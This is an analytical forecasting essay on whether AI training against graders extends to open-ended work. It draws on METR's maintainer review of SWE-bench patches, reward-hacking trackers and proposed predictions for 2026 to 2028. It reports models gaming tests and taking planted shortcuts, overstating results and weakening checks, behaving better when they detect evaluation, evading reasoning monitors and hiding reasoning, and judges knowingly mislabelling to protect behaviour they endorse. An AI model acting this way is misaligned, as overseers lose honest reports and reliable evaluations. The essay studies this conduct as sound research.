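METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is the clearest public comparison of automated and expert verdicts on the same work. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. For each issue, an agent writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, and an automated grader runs tests on it. METR wanted to know whether the projects' *maintainers*, who decide which changes go in, would accept the patches that passed.

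METR had four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 of the patches that five AI models had written for 95 issues. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They could accept it or request changes, and they gave a reason for each rejection.

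METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The assumption probably caused little error on SWE-bench Verified, whose builders had people screen out tests that reject valid fixes. It could cause more error elsewhere. OpenAI warns that tests attached to real changes can be too strict, because programmers write them to confirm one particular solution.

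Maintainers are also inconsistent. To measure this, METR gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR divides by this figure, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. The division assumes that inconsistency lowers the acceptance rate of AI and human patches by the same proportion. Some maintainers may also have recognised a merged patch, which would raise the 68% and make the models' adjusted scores too low.

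Claude 3.5 Sonnet's patches passed the tests on 30 of 95 attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's passed on 63 of 95. The five models together passed on 265 of 475 attempts, or 56%. The adjusted maintainer score was about 24 points lower on average. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without it, LeadDev puts the rejected share at between half and two-thirds, depending on the model.

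For a forecast, the change in the gap matters more than its size. METR calculated both in several ways, with standard errors in brackets here:

| Version of the comparison | Average gap, in points | Growth of the gap, in points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted, all five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Unadjusted, all five models | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Adjusted, only models that led the field at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
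| Adjusted, Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| Adjusted, scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |

Every version shows a large gap. It is much less certain that the gap is growing, since the growth nearly disappears among the leading models and the gap shrinks for scikit-learn. METR calls the growth weak evidence that the maintainers' score is rising more slowly, which seems right.

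Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches also help to separate the two views. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches they accepted barely rose, but many failures shifted from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality. The stall view predicts this shift, because the tests don't measure code quality. But from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality. So code quality can improve even though the tests don't measure it, but METR's data don't show whether the improvement came from better graders, other training or transfer.

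METR doesn't claim that the agents can't write acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without the projects' usual automatic checks, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

The patches were also short, with the human versions changing about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in METR's earlier study, in which its own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. If tests miss more in longer work, the gap could be wider for large changes. Repeating the newer study on late-2026 models, with some long changes included, would give a good early sign for software. The same design would work for memos, with analysts reviewing a mix of memos that a rubric-guided judge had passed and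 memos that buyers had used.

### Independently measured reward hacking

Outsiders can also test how often finished models cheat. In late 2026 the safety testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 20 models. One of its measures is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. In November 2026 the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

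iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, fills in the rest of the range. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places.

Other tests give very different figures. In CheatBench, from CAIS, researchers leave something like a finished solution where the model can find it and don't forbid its use. In September 2026, Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* reported cheating rates from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6. IT Brew later listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 11% and the next best model at 39%. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted rule-breaking by five models in hacking exercises. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute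 tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats these as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

| Test | Behaviour counted | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Cheating on ordinary tasks | 0.8% | 62.8% |
| CheatBench, later values | Taking a planted shortcut | 11% | 78% |
| AISI | Breaking the rules of hacking exercises | 7.8% | 14.1% |

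A single cheating rate from one test therefore means little, and a forecaster should follow the same test over time. Even then, the average can hide large differences between scenarios. A rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could come from a model that cheats in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the others. On CheatBench, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of some game tasks and in 100% of the knowledge-work scenarios, which included writing reports. Reports are much closer to a diligence memo than games are, so the separate rate for knowledge work is the one to watch.

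Researchers haven't established that cheating grows with capability. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found mixed results. In a study by the coding company Cursor, more capable models generally cheated more, except OpenAI's. ImpossibleBench found the same pattern, except in Anthropic's models, and SpecBench found the reverse pattern. AISI saw no clear link and thinks training techniques, including alignment training, matter a good deal. The three GPT models it tested had cheating rates of 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% in order of release. If each had about as many runs as GPT-5.4 (475), those differences could be due to chance.

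Task difficulty matters more consistently. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Rogero reports from this work that models that don't cheat on the standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions. A low cheating rate on ordinary tasks is therefore weak evidence that training has stopped rewarding shortcuts on hard ones.

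High rates of cheating also spoil other measurements. METR's estimate of the longest task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR considers none of these values reliable.

Cheating rates are only indirect evidence for the forecast. They suggest how many loopholes the training tasks left open, mostly in work that programs grade. If a rate falls because those loopholes were closed, that supports the view that the range of trainable tasks will keep widening. The support is weaker if the model has only learned to behave well when it seems to be under test.

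### Signs that mislead

Rising scores on rubric benchmarks are the easiest sign to find and the least useful. Scores would rise under either view, because a policy trained on rubrics learns what rubrics reward whether or not experts see better work. Agents can also reach a right answer through bad work. Scale Labs tested 16 agent systems on 750 real patient cases. All of them sometimes gave a firm verdict on too little evidence, and as many as a fifth of the correct verdicts relied on a line of inquiry that the case writers had ruled out. A rubric that checked only the verdict would have given those verdicts full credit.

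Consensus between judges can also mislead, because judges share errors and can agree more with each other without moving closer to experts. A judge's own preferences may cause some of these errors. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly digest of research, describes judges built on Claude that, in the worst case, knowingly gave the wrong label 86% of the time when the right one would have trained away behaviour they endorsed. A panel of judges with the same preference would agree on the wrong label, and a developer who looked only at consensus would miss the error.

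A model can cheat less in a test because it recognises the test, so a fall in visible misbehaviour does not necessarily mean less reward hacking. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models against covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. It adds that the models' growing ability to notice tests may distort these results.

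The researchers checked this by editing the models' written reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed remarks about being in a test and decreased when they added such remarks, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. So part of the improvement may have come from the models behaving better only when they thought they were being tested. Anthropic found a similar split in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Corrective training made it look well behaved in chat, but it kept misbehaving in programming, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

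Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's own safety report, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. This casts some doubt on the best result in Gray Swan's tracker, 0.8%. The figure may still be accurate, but outsiders can't tell from it alone. METR made the same general point about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating was at least easy to see. It said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

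Training can teach a model to hide its cheating in the same way that it teaches a model to exploit a judge. Rogero describes research in which developers added a monitor of the model's reasoning to the training signal. The monitor became another grader, and the models could learn to hide their reasoning and keep cheating.

Real use offers a partial check, because a model is less likely to treat it as a test. Transluce, a research organisation, examined transcripts of people working with coding agents and found agents overstating their success and weakening the processes meant to check their work. Rogero reports that nearly 2% of the transcripts contained a severe case. A drop in that figure would be stronger evidence of improvement than a drop on a benchmark.

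### What only developers can see

The other three signs depend on records that developers keep. The earliest sign would be a gap between training score and reference score, because it can open within a single run, months before the model's release. Published values come from academic-scale experiments, such as the 44-point gap that Yang and colleagues recorded late in a medical training run. No leading developer routinely publishes both scores over the course of training for its main models.

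Some disclosures come close. Rogero reproduces a chart from the Qwen team, which builds the Chinese company Alibaba's models, showing a coding score against training steps with and without a tool that blocked cheating. In April 2026 OpenAI explained why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. A reward model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had given higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures, and OpenAI had then used the resulting outputs to train further models. OpenAI identified the grader, its error and the effect on the policy, which is more than most developers reveal. But people had already noticed the goblins, and nobody outside the company would notice a subtler error, such as a judge that slightly overrated confident legal advice.

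The share of training that models grade would show whether developers trust model judges enough to rely on them. No large developer appears to publish it. Kantrowitz reported Scale AI's statement that reinforcement learning makes up more than half of its training work, but that figure covers every kind of grader and only one supplier. Counting attempts comes closer to measuring what shapes the trained model than counting tasks does. If a laboratory trains on 9,000 coding tasks with 8 attempts each and 1,000 memo tasks with 16 attempts each, and models grade only the memos, they grade 10% of the tasks but 18% of the attempts (16,000 of 88,000).

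Spending on expert graders is similarly hidden. The $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly planned to spend on training environments includes software and task design, so it doesn't show what experts cost. Even a known total would be ambiguous without the number of fields that improved. Suppose a laboratory pays experts $20 million in 2027 and independent comparisons confirm gains in four new fields, then it pays $60 million in 2028 and they confirm gains in three more. The range of trainable tasks has widened, but the cost per field has risen from $5 million to $20 million, the kind of slowdown we would expect from the formula by Aouad and colleagues. If the $60 million had produced gains in 20 fields, the cost per field would have fallen to $3 million, and the case for continued widening would look much stronger.

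Four disclosures would make these signs visible:

- the share of training attempts in each field that went to exact checks, scaffolded checks, rubric-guided judges and unaided judges
- training and reference scores from the same points in a run, continued past the reference peak, with a description of who or what supplied the reference
- expert hours per field, with time spent writing rubrics and reference answers separate from time spent judging attempts
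- the results of blind expert comparisons from before and after training, including fields where experts saw no gain

The last item matters because outsiders can't tell a field that a laboratory tried and abandoned from one that nobody tried. Developers will be reluctant to publish most of this information, since it shows competitors where they are investing and what works. An outside evaluator with access to the records could confirm the figures without releasing the tasks. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes a partial precedent, Anthropic's plan to bring METR inside for an independent review of its hacking incidents. That review concerns what models did, not how training scored them, but an evaluator with similar access could also ask for the grading records.

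## Predictions for 2026 to 2028 that would tell the views apart

An indicator such as expert agreement can rise and fall for years while each side finds support in it. It becomes a prediction when forecasters write down beforehand which value would count and when they will check. A useful prediction here has to be *resolvable*, meaning that people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether it came true, and *discriminating*, meaning that people who hold different views would give it different odds.

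### Wording a prediction

"AI will write good diligence memos by 2028" has a date and little else. A resolvable version also needs a named measure, a source and a threshold:

- Measure: how often analysts prefer a memo from a model trained on memos against a grader to one from the same model before that training. Three analysts judge each pair without knowing which memo is which, and none of them wrote the rubric.
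- Source: a published comparison of at least 200 pairs, run by someone other than the developer.
- Threshold: the trained model wins at least 60% of the pairs.
- Date: 31 December 2028.

If the two models wrote equally good memos, chance would typically move the trained model's share about 3.5 points away from 50%. A share of 60% would be nearly three times that far from 50%, so luck would be an unlikely explanation.

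The wording also needs a rule for silence. If nobody runs the comparison, the prediction should be void, not failed.

### How far a result should move someone

Suppose people who hold the widening view give the memo prediction a 70% chance, and people who hold the stall view give it 20%. These percentages, and all others attached to a view below, are illustrative. They are inferred from each side's arguments, and neither side has published them.

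If the prediction comes true, the odds between the two views change by a factor of

0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5

If the prediction comes true, someone who had thought the two views equally likely would favour widening by 3.5 to 1, or 78%. If it fails, which has a 30% chance if the widening view is right and an 80% chance if the stalling view is right, the same person would put widening at 27%.

People who hold the transfer view expect open-ended work to improve whether or not it has its own grader, so they might give the memo prediction a 65% chance. Success would then multiply the odds of widening against transfer by only 0.70/0.65, or 1.08. To separate the two views better, the analysts could compare the memo-trained model with one given the same amount of extra training on code, rather than with the model before training. Those who hold the transfer view would expect these two models to write about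 equally good memos, so they might give a 60% win rate only a 20% chance.

A prediction may fail to tell the views apart if it uses a poor measure. If a judge with the training rubric replaced the analysts, holders of the stall view would also expect a higher score, because they think training raises such scores whether or not quality improves. They might put the chance of success at 60%, which would lower the factor from 3.5 to 1.17.

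Two successes that each carry a factor of 3.5 multiply to about 12 only if they are independent evidence. If a laboratory trained one model on memos and legal advice with the same judge and reported gains in both, that would be closer to one result than two.

### How earlier forecasts did

In July 2025, Wei claimed that AI would solve any solvable problem with all five of his properties "in the next few years". The claim has held up well so far, but it can't be scored as written. If a problem is still unsolved in 2028, a defender can reply that it may not be solvable or that a few years haven't passed. To score the claim, someone would have to list the problems in advance and set a date.

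Events have gone in Wei's direction. Naam, in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, expects AI to far exceed people in highly verifiable fields, and points to OpenAI's recently reported solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. A year earlier, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of these problems by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is 4% a year. Assuming the proof holds up, the experts' forecast was too slow, though a single event can't show by how much.

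The same panel also underestimated progress on hard programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. A reader commented under the post that the set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and two more or fewer would have moved its score by 13 points.

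Forecasters in a different survey did better. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting fast progress, to predict the best scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecast with the result:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
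| RE-Bench | Machine learning engineering (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software issues | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

Part of this success came from timing. While the survey was still open, OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%. About two-thirds of the participants answered after that, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

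A program can grade all five benchmarks, so all sides of this debate expect progress on them. Survey participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, which also shows that benchmark questions do little to tell the views apart. The forecasters were much less accurate outside benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion.

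None of these forecasts covered whether experts would see improvement in open-ended work after training, so nobody has a track record on the question that matters most here. Specialist knowledge may not help much either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with proven forecasting records, did equally well overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Some prominent forecasts also resolve too late to be useful. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence, on a demanding definition, is 2050.

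The forecasting site Metaculus runs another kind of test, a contest between AI forecasters and professionals. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reports that the professionals were still ahead in spring 2026. On a separate benchmark, ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is sound. A prediction that AI will match experts should be tested by having both answer the same questions at the same time.

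A prediction that AI will overtake Metaculus's professional forecasters would be easy to check but would do little to tell the views apart, because forecasting questions have exact answers and a model can practise on thousands that have already resolved.

### Open-ended research and InnovationEval

Research is a better test because agents have to choose what to try. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe InnovationEval, a test that Epoch AI built to find out whether agents can invent a machine learning technique as good as one that people recently published. The researchers chose a paper that the models had never seen, on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave each agent a strong existing method as a baseline, 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access,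 and told it to develop something better. Its score is the share of the human improvement that it achieved:

score = (agent's result − baseline) / (SDPO's result − baseline)

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 35% on a generous reading and 15% on a stricter one. The difference comes mostly from training speed. Suppose the baseline reaches 40 points and SDPO reaches 60. An agent's method that eventually reaches 47 achieves 7/20, or 35%, of the improvement. If it has reached only 43 by the time SDPO finishes training, it scores 3/20, or 15%. Sol's gain also seems to have come from copying methods it already had access to. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no gain.

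Both models overstated their results. When they failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best. If identical runs differ by a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five is on average 2.3 points above the true level, which in the example above would look like 12% of the human improvement. In its notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye removed these gains, but only after checking the transcripts by hand.

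The benchmark will be hard to repeat because each new round will need a new paper. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out before Epoch AI had finished its write-up, had probably already trained on the SDPO paper. They still didn't match it, so agents have trouble carrying out ideas as well as finding them. Scores could rise in a later round just because the new paper is easier to match. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol on the new paper too would show how much of any rise came from the change of paper. Epoch AI plans to expand and repeat the test but gives no date.

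InnovationEval's final score comes from measured performance, so an unreliable judge can't be the reason for a low score, and the practice view explains it better. Training a model once through 1,000 such projects, with eight attempts at each, would take 24 million hours of chip time. A model that does well on InnovationEval without that practice would have gained the skill largely by transfer.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* introduces a related test called *shadow evaluations*, in which an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes the trial on two submissions to the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and a $3,000 budget for model use, plus computing credits. The original authors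 gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course.

The agents also had models review their drafts. These reviewers mostly returned a "weak reject" on work that the human experts rejected outright. The agents gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer, even though no training was involved. However, the authors knew they were grading an agent and may have been harder on it for that reason.

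Developers' own figures look much better. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated share of two- to four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of four- to eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. That could matter a lot, because agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running models. If these were the only two kinds of task, raising the share of monitoring tasks from 20% to 50% would lift overall success from 36% to 52% even if the agents did not improve.

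METR has proposed measuring research ability by an *expenditure horizon*, the budget below which an agent achieves the same improvement for less money than a human researcher, and above which the human is cheaper. In a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, METR's estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300 across six models, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

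Model judges are a poor substitute for these measurements. In *MLRC-Bench* (2025), model judges rated how innovative the agents' ideas were, and their ratings did not match how well the ideas performed.

### Nine predictions

Only the freelance prediction in the table has a close counterpart on a public forecasting site. The wording and thresholds of the others are new. All the odds are inferred and assume that someone runs the test, so a prediction nobody tests is void. Every deadline is 31 December of the year shown.

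| Prediction | By | Widening view | Stall view | Something else sets the limit | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert agreement: on new models' work for GDPval tasks, a judge agrees with an expert at least as often as two experts agree with each other | 2027 | 80% | 40% | Transfer 70%, practice 70% | If experts rarely agree, the bar is low |
| Lasting gains: at the end of a public training run on open-ended work, blind experts prefer the final model to both the untrained one and the one from halfway | 2027 | 60% | 15% | Transfer 40%, practice 45% | A short run may end before quality peaks |
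| Freelance projects: the best Remote Labor Index score reaches 50% | 2027 | 55% | 30% | Transfer 55%, practice 35% | Larger models or better tools could raise it without better graders |
| Diligence memos: blind analysts prefer the memo-trained model to one with equal extra training on code in 60% of pairs | 2028 | 65% | 15% | Transfer 20%, practice 55% | The memo-trained model may win on layout |
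| Short stories: blind readers with writing degrees prefer a model trained against a grader to the same model before training in 60% of pairs | 2028 | 45% | 10% | Transfer 30%, practice 40% | A small group of readers may share one taste |
| New training method: on InnovationEval, an agent that has never seen the human paper achieves half of its improvement | 2027 | 45% | 30% | Transfer 55%, practice 15% | Leaked papers, lucky reruns or an easier paper |
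| Research papers: the original authors would accept at least three of ten agent papers in a shadow evaluation | 2028 | 40% | 10% | Transfer 40%, practice 10% | Authors who know that an agent wrote the paper may be biased |
| Training mix: a leading developer states that judges without reference answers grade over half of its reinforcement learning attempts | 2028 | 45% | 10% | Transfer 15%, practice 25% | A developer can use judges widely and gain little |
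| Reward hacking: on CheatBench's knowledge-work scenarios, the newest main models of three developers each cheat in under 10% of runs | 2027 | 55% | 30% | Transfer 45%, practice 45% | Models may recognise the test |

The expert-agreement prediction needs fresh judgments from experts. The 71% agreement between experts on GDPval comes from older work, and using it for new models would mean relying on the kind of frozen baseline that Good Judgment criticises. Scoring by agreement with experts can also underrate the best judges, because a judge loses points when it is right and the expert is wrong. In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect says that experts hired to write test questions are sometimes slightly wrong and that models now catch the mistakes. Using the majority view of several experts would reduce this problem.

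To show lasting gains, a run has to continue until the training score has nearly stopped rising. Goel and colleagues stopped at step 100, before the decline, so their 70% preference from experts wouldn't meet this condition. The condition deliberately excludes early gains because the stall view allows for them and predicts that they end.

The stories should be complete and at least 2,000 words long, because the best evidence on fiction so far comes from passages of up to 450 words. The model must also have been trained against a grader, so that gains from imitation, such as those from training ChatGPT on famous authors' books, don't count.

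The training-mix prediction excludes judges that only compare an answer with a reference answer. Otherwise a developer could pass the threshold by using a language model to check whether "one half" matches "0.5". The threshold should count attempts rather than tasks.

Progress on reward hacking is hardest to show in knowledge work, because Claude Fable 5.1 took the planted shortcut in every such scenario. Testers could repeat some scenarios with the signs of an evaluation removed. If a model that had rarely cheated began to cheat in these versions, its earlier low rate would show that it had recognized the test.

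### Which results will arrive first

The earliest date is 31 December 2026, when the play-money prediction market Manifold resolves *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score*. The question covers the highest official score by that date on the Remote Labor Index, the test of real freelance projects. Its rules are a good model for precise wording. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a person's work, the AI's computing can't cost more than a person's wages for the same job, and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project decides disputes.

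In February 2026 traders gave a 26% chance that the best score would be below 20%, a 24% chance that it would be between 20% and 30%, and about a 50% chance that it would be 30% or more. The best score is now around 20%. Unless a much better result appears in the last weeks of the year, the market will resolve in the lower half of what traders expected. This would mildly surprise people who expected fast progress. It would be weak evidence about graders, because freelance projects also require long files, software tools and persistence. The table therefore uses a higher threshold at a later date, when the two views' predictions should differ more.

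The cheating rates should be the first results available in 2027, because outsiders can run that test as soon as a model is released. Results on expert agreement could follow within weeks if someone paid for the labels. A new InnovationEval round depends on Epoch AI's schedule and on a suitable paper appearing after the models' training data ends. The test of lasting gains requires a developer or university team to publish a full training run. A university could afford it with a small model, but a result from a 7-billion-parameter policy and a much stronger judge would not show whether the most capable models could be trained in the same way.

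The predictions about memos, stories, research papers and the training mix probably won't resolve before 2028. They matter more to the forecast, which is about how many kinds of work will have expert-confirmed gains by the end of that year. Someone who wants an earlier answer could ask the same questions about the end of 2027 with a threshold of 55%, but would need at least 800 pairs for that 5-point lead over chance to be nearly three standard errors.

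### Which result would count against each view

The probabilities in the table are rough, and the conclusions depend on them. If people who expect a stall gave the memo prediction 30% instead of 15%, success would multiply the odds in favour of widening by 2.2 instead of 4.3. Forecasters on each side should therefore record their own numbers before the results are known. AI Digest's yearly survey already collects predictions in advance and could add questions on open-ended work.

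The strongest evidence against the widening view would be if the best judges in 2027 still agreed with experts less than experts agreed with each other. That would move the odds by a factor of three towards a stall (0.60/0.20), because continued widening needs good judges. If the judges did match experts, the odds in favour of widening would only double, because judges could match experts on finished work and still fail under training. A failed memo comparison after a serious attempt would move the odds towards a stall by a further factor of about 2.4, though the two failures would partly reflect the same weakness.

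Lasting gains, or success with memos or stories, would be the strongest evidence against the stall view. By the table's estimates, each would multiply the odds in favour of widening by 4 to 4.5. Lasting gains would be the most direct test, because the stall view's central claim is that quality stops rising while the score keeps climbing. One success in medicine or memos would still leave a partial stall possible. Success with stories would be much harder to reconcile with any version of the view, because experts agree least about stories and criteria for them are hardest to write. Failure with stories would be weak evidence, because even people who expect widening give success there less than an even chance.

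The most damaging result for the transfer view would be a memo-trained model that wrote clearly better memos than a code-trained one. That would show that open-ended work still gains a lot from its own grader, and would favour widening over transfer by a factor of 3.25. If the two models wrote equally good memos and both beat the model before training, that would support transfer and answer Toner's question about how far gains carry over in developers' favour. If neither beat the model before training, that would also count against transfer.

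A high InnovationEval score would favor the transfer view over the practice view by a factor of 3.7, provided the developer hadn't trained the agent on many similar projects. Patel argues that models struggle with work they can't repeat thousands of times. If so, InnovationEval scores should stay low for some years even as scores on short, repeatable tasks continue to rise. A high score wouldn't weaken that argument if the developer had used tens of millions of chip-hours to train the model on similar projects, so Epoch AI would need to ask developers how they trained each model.
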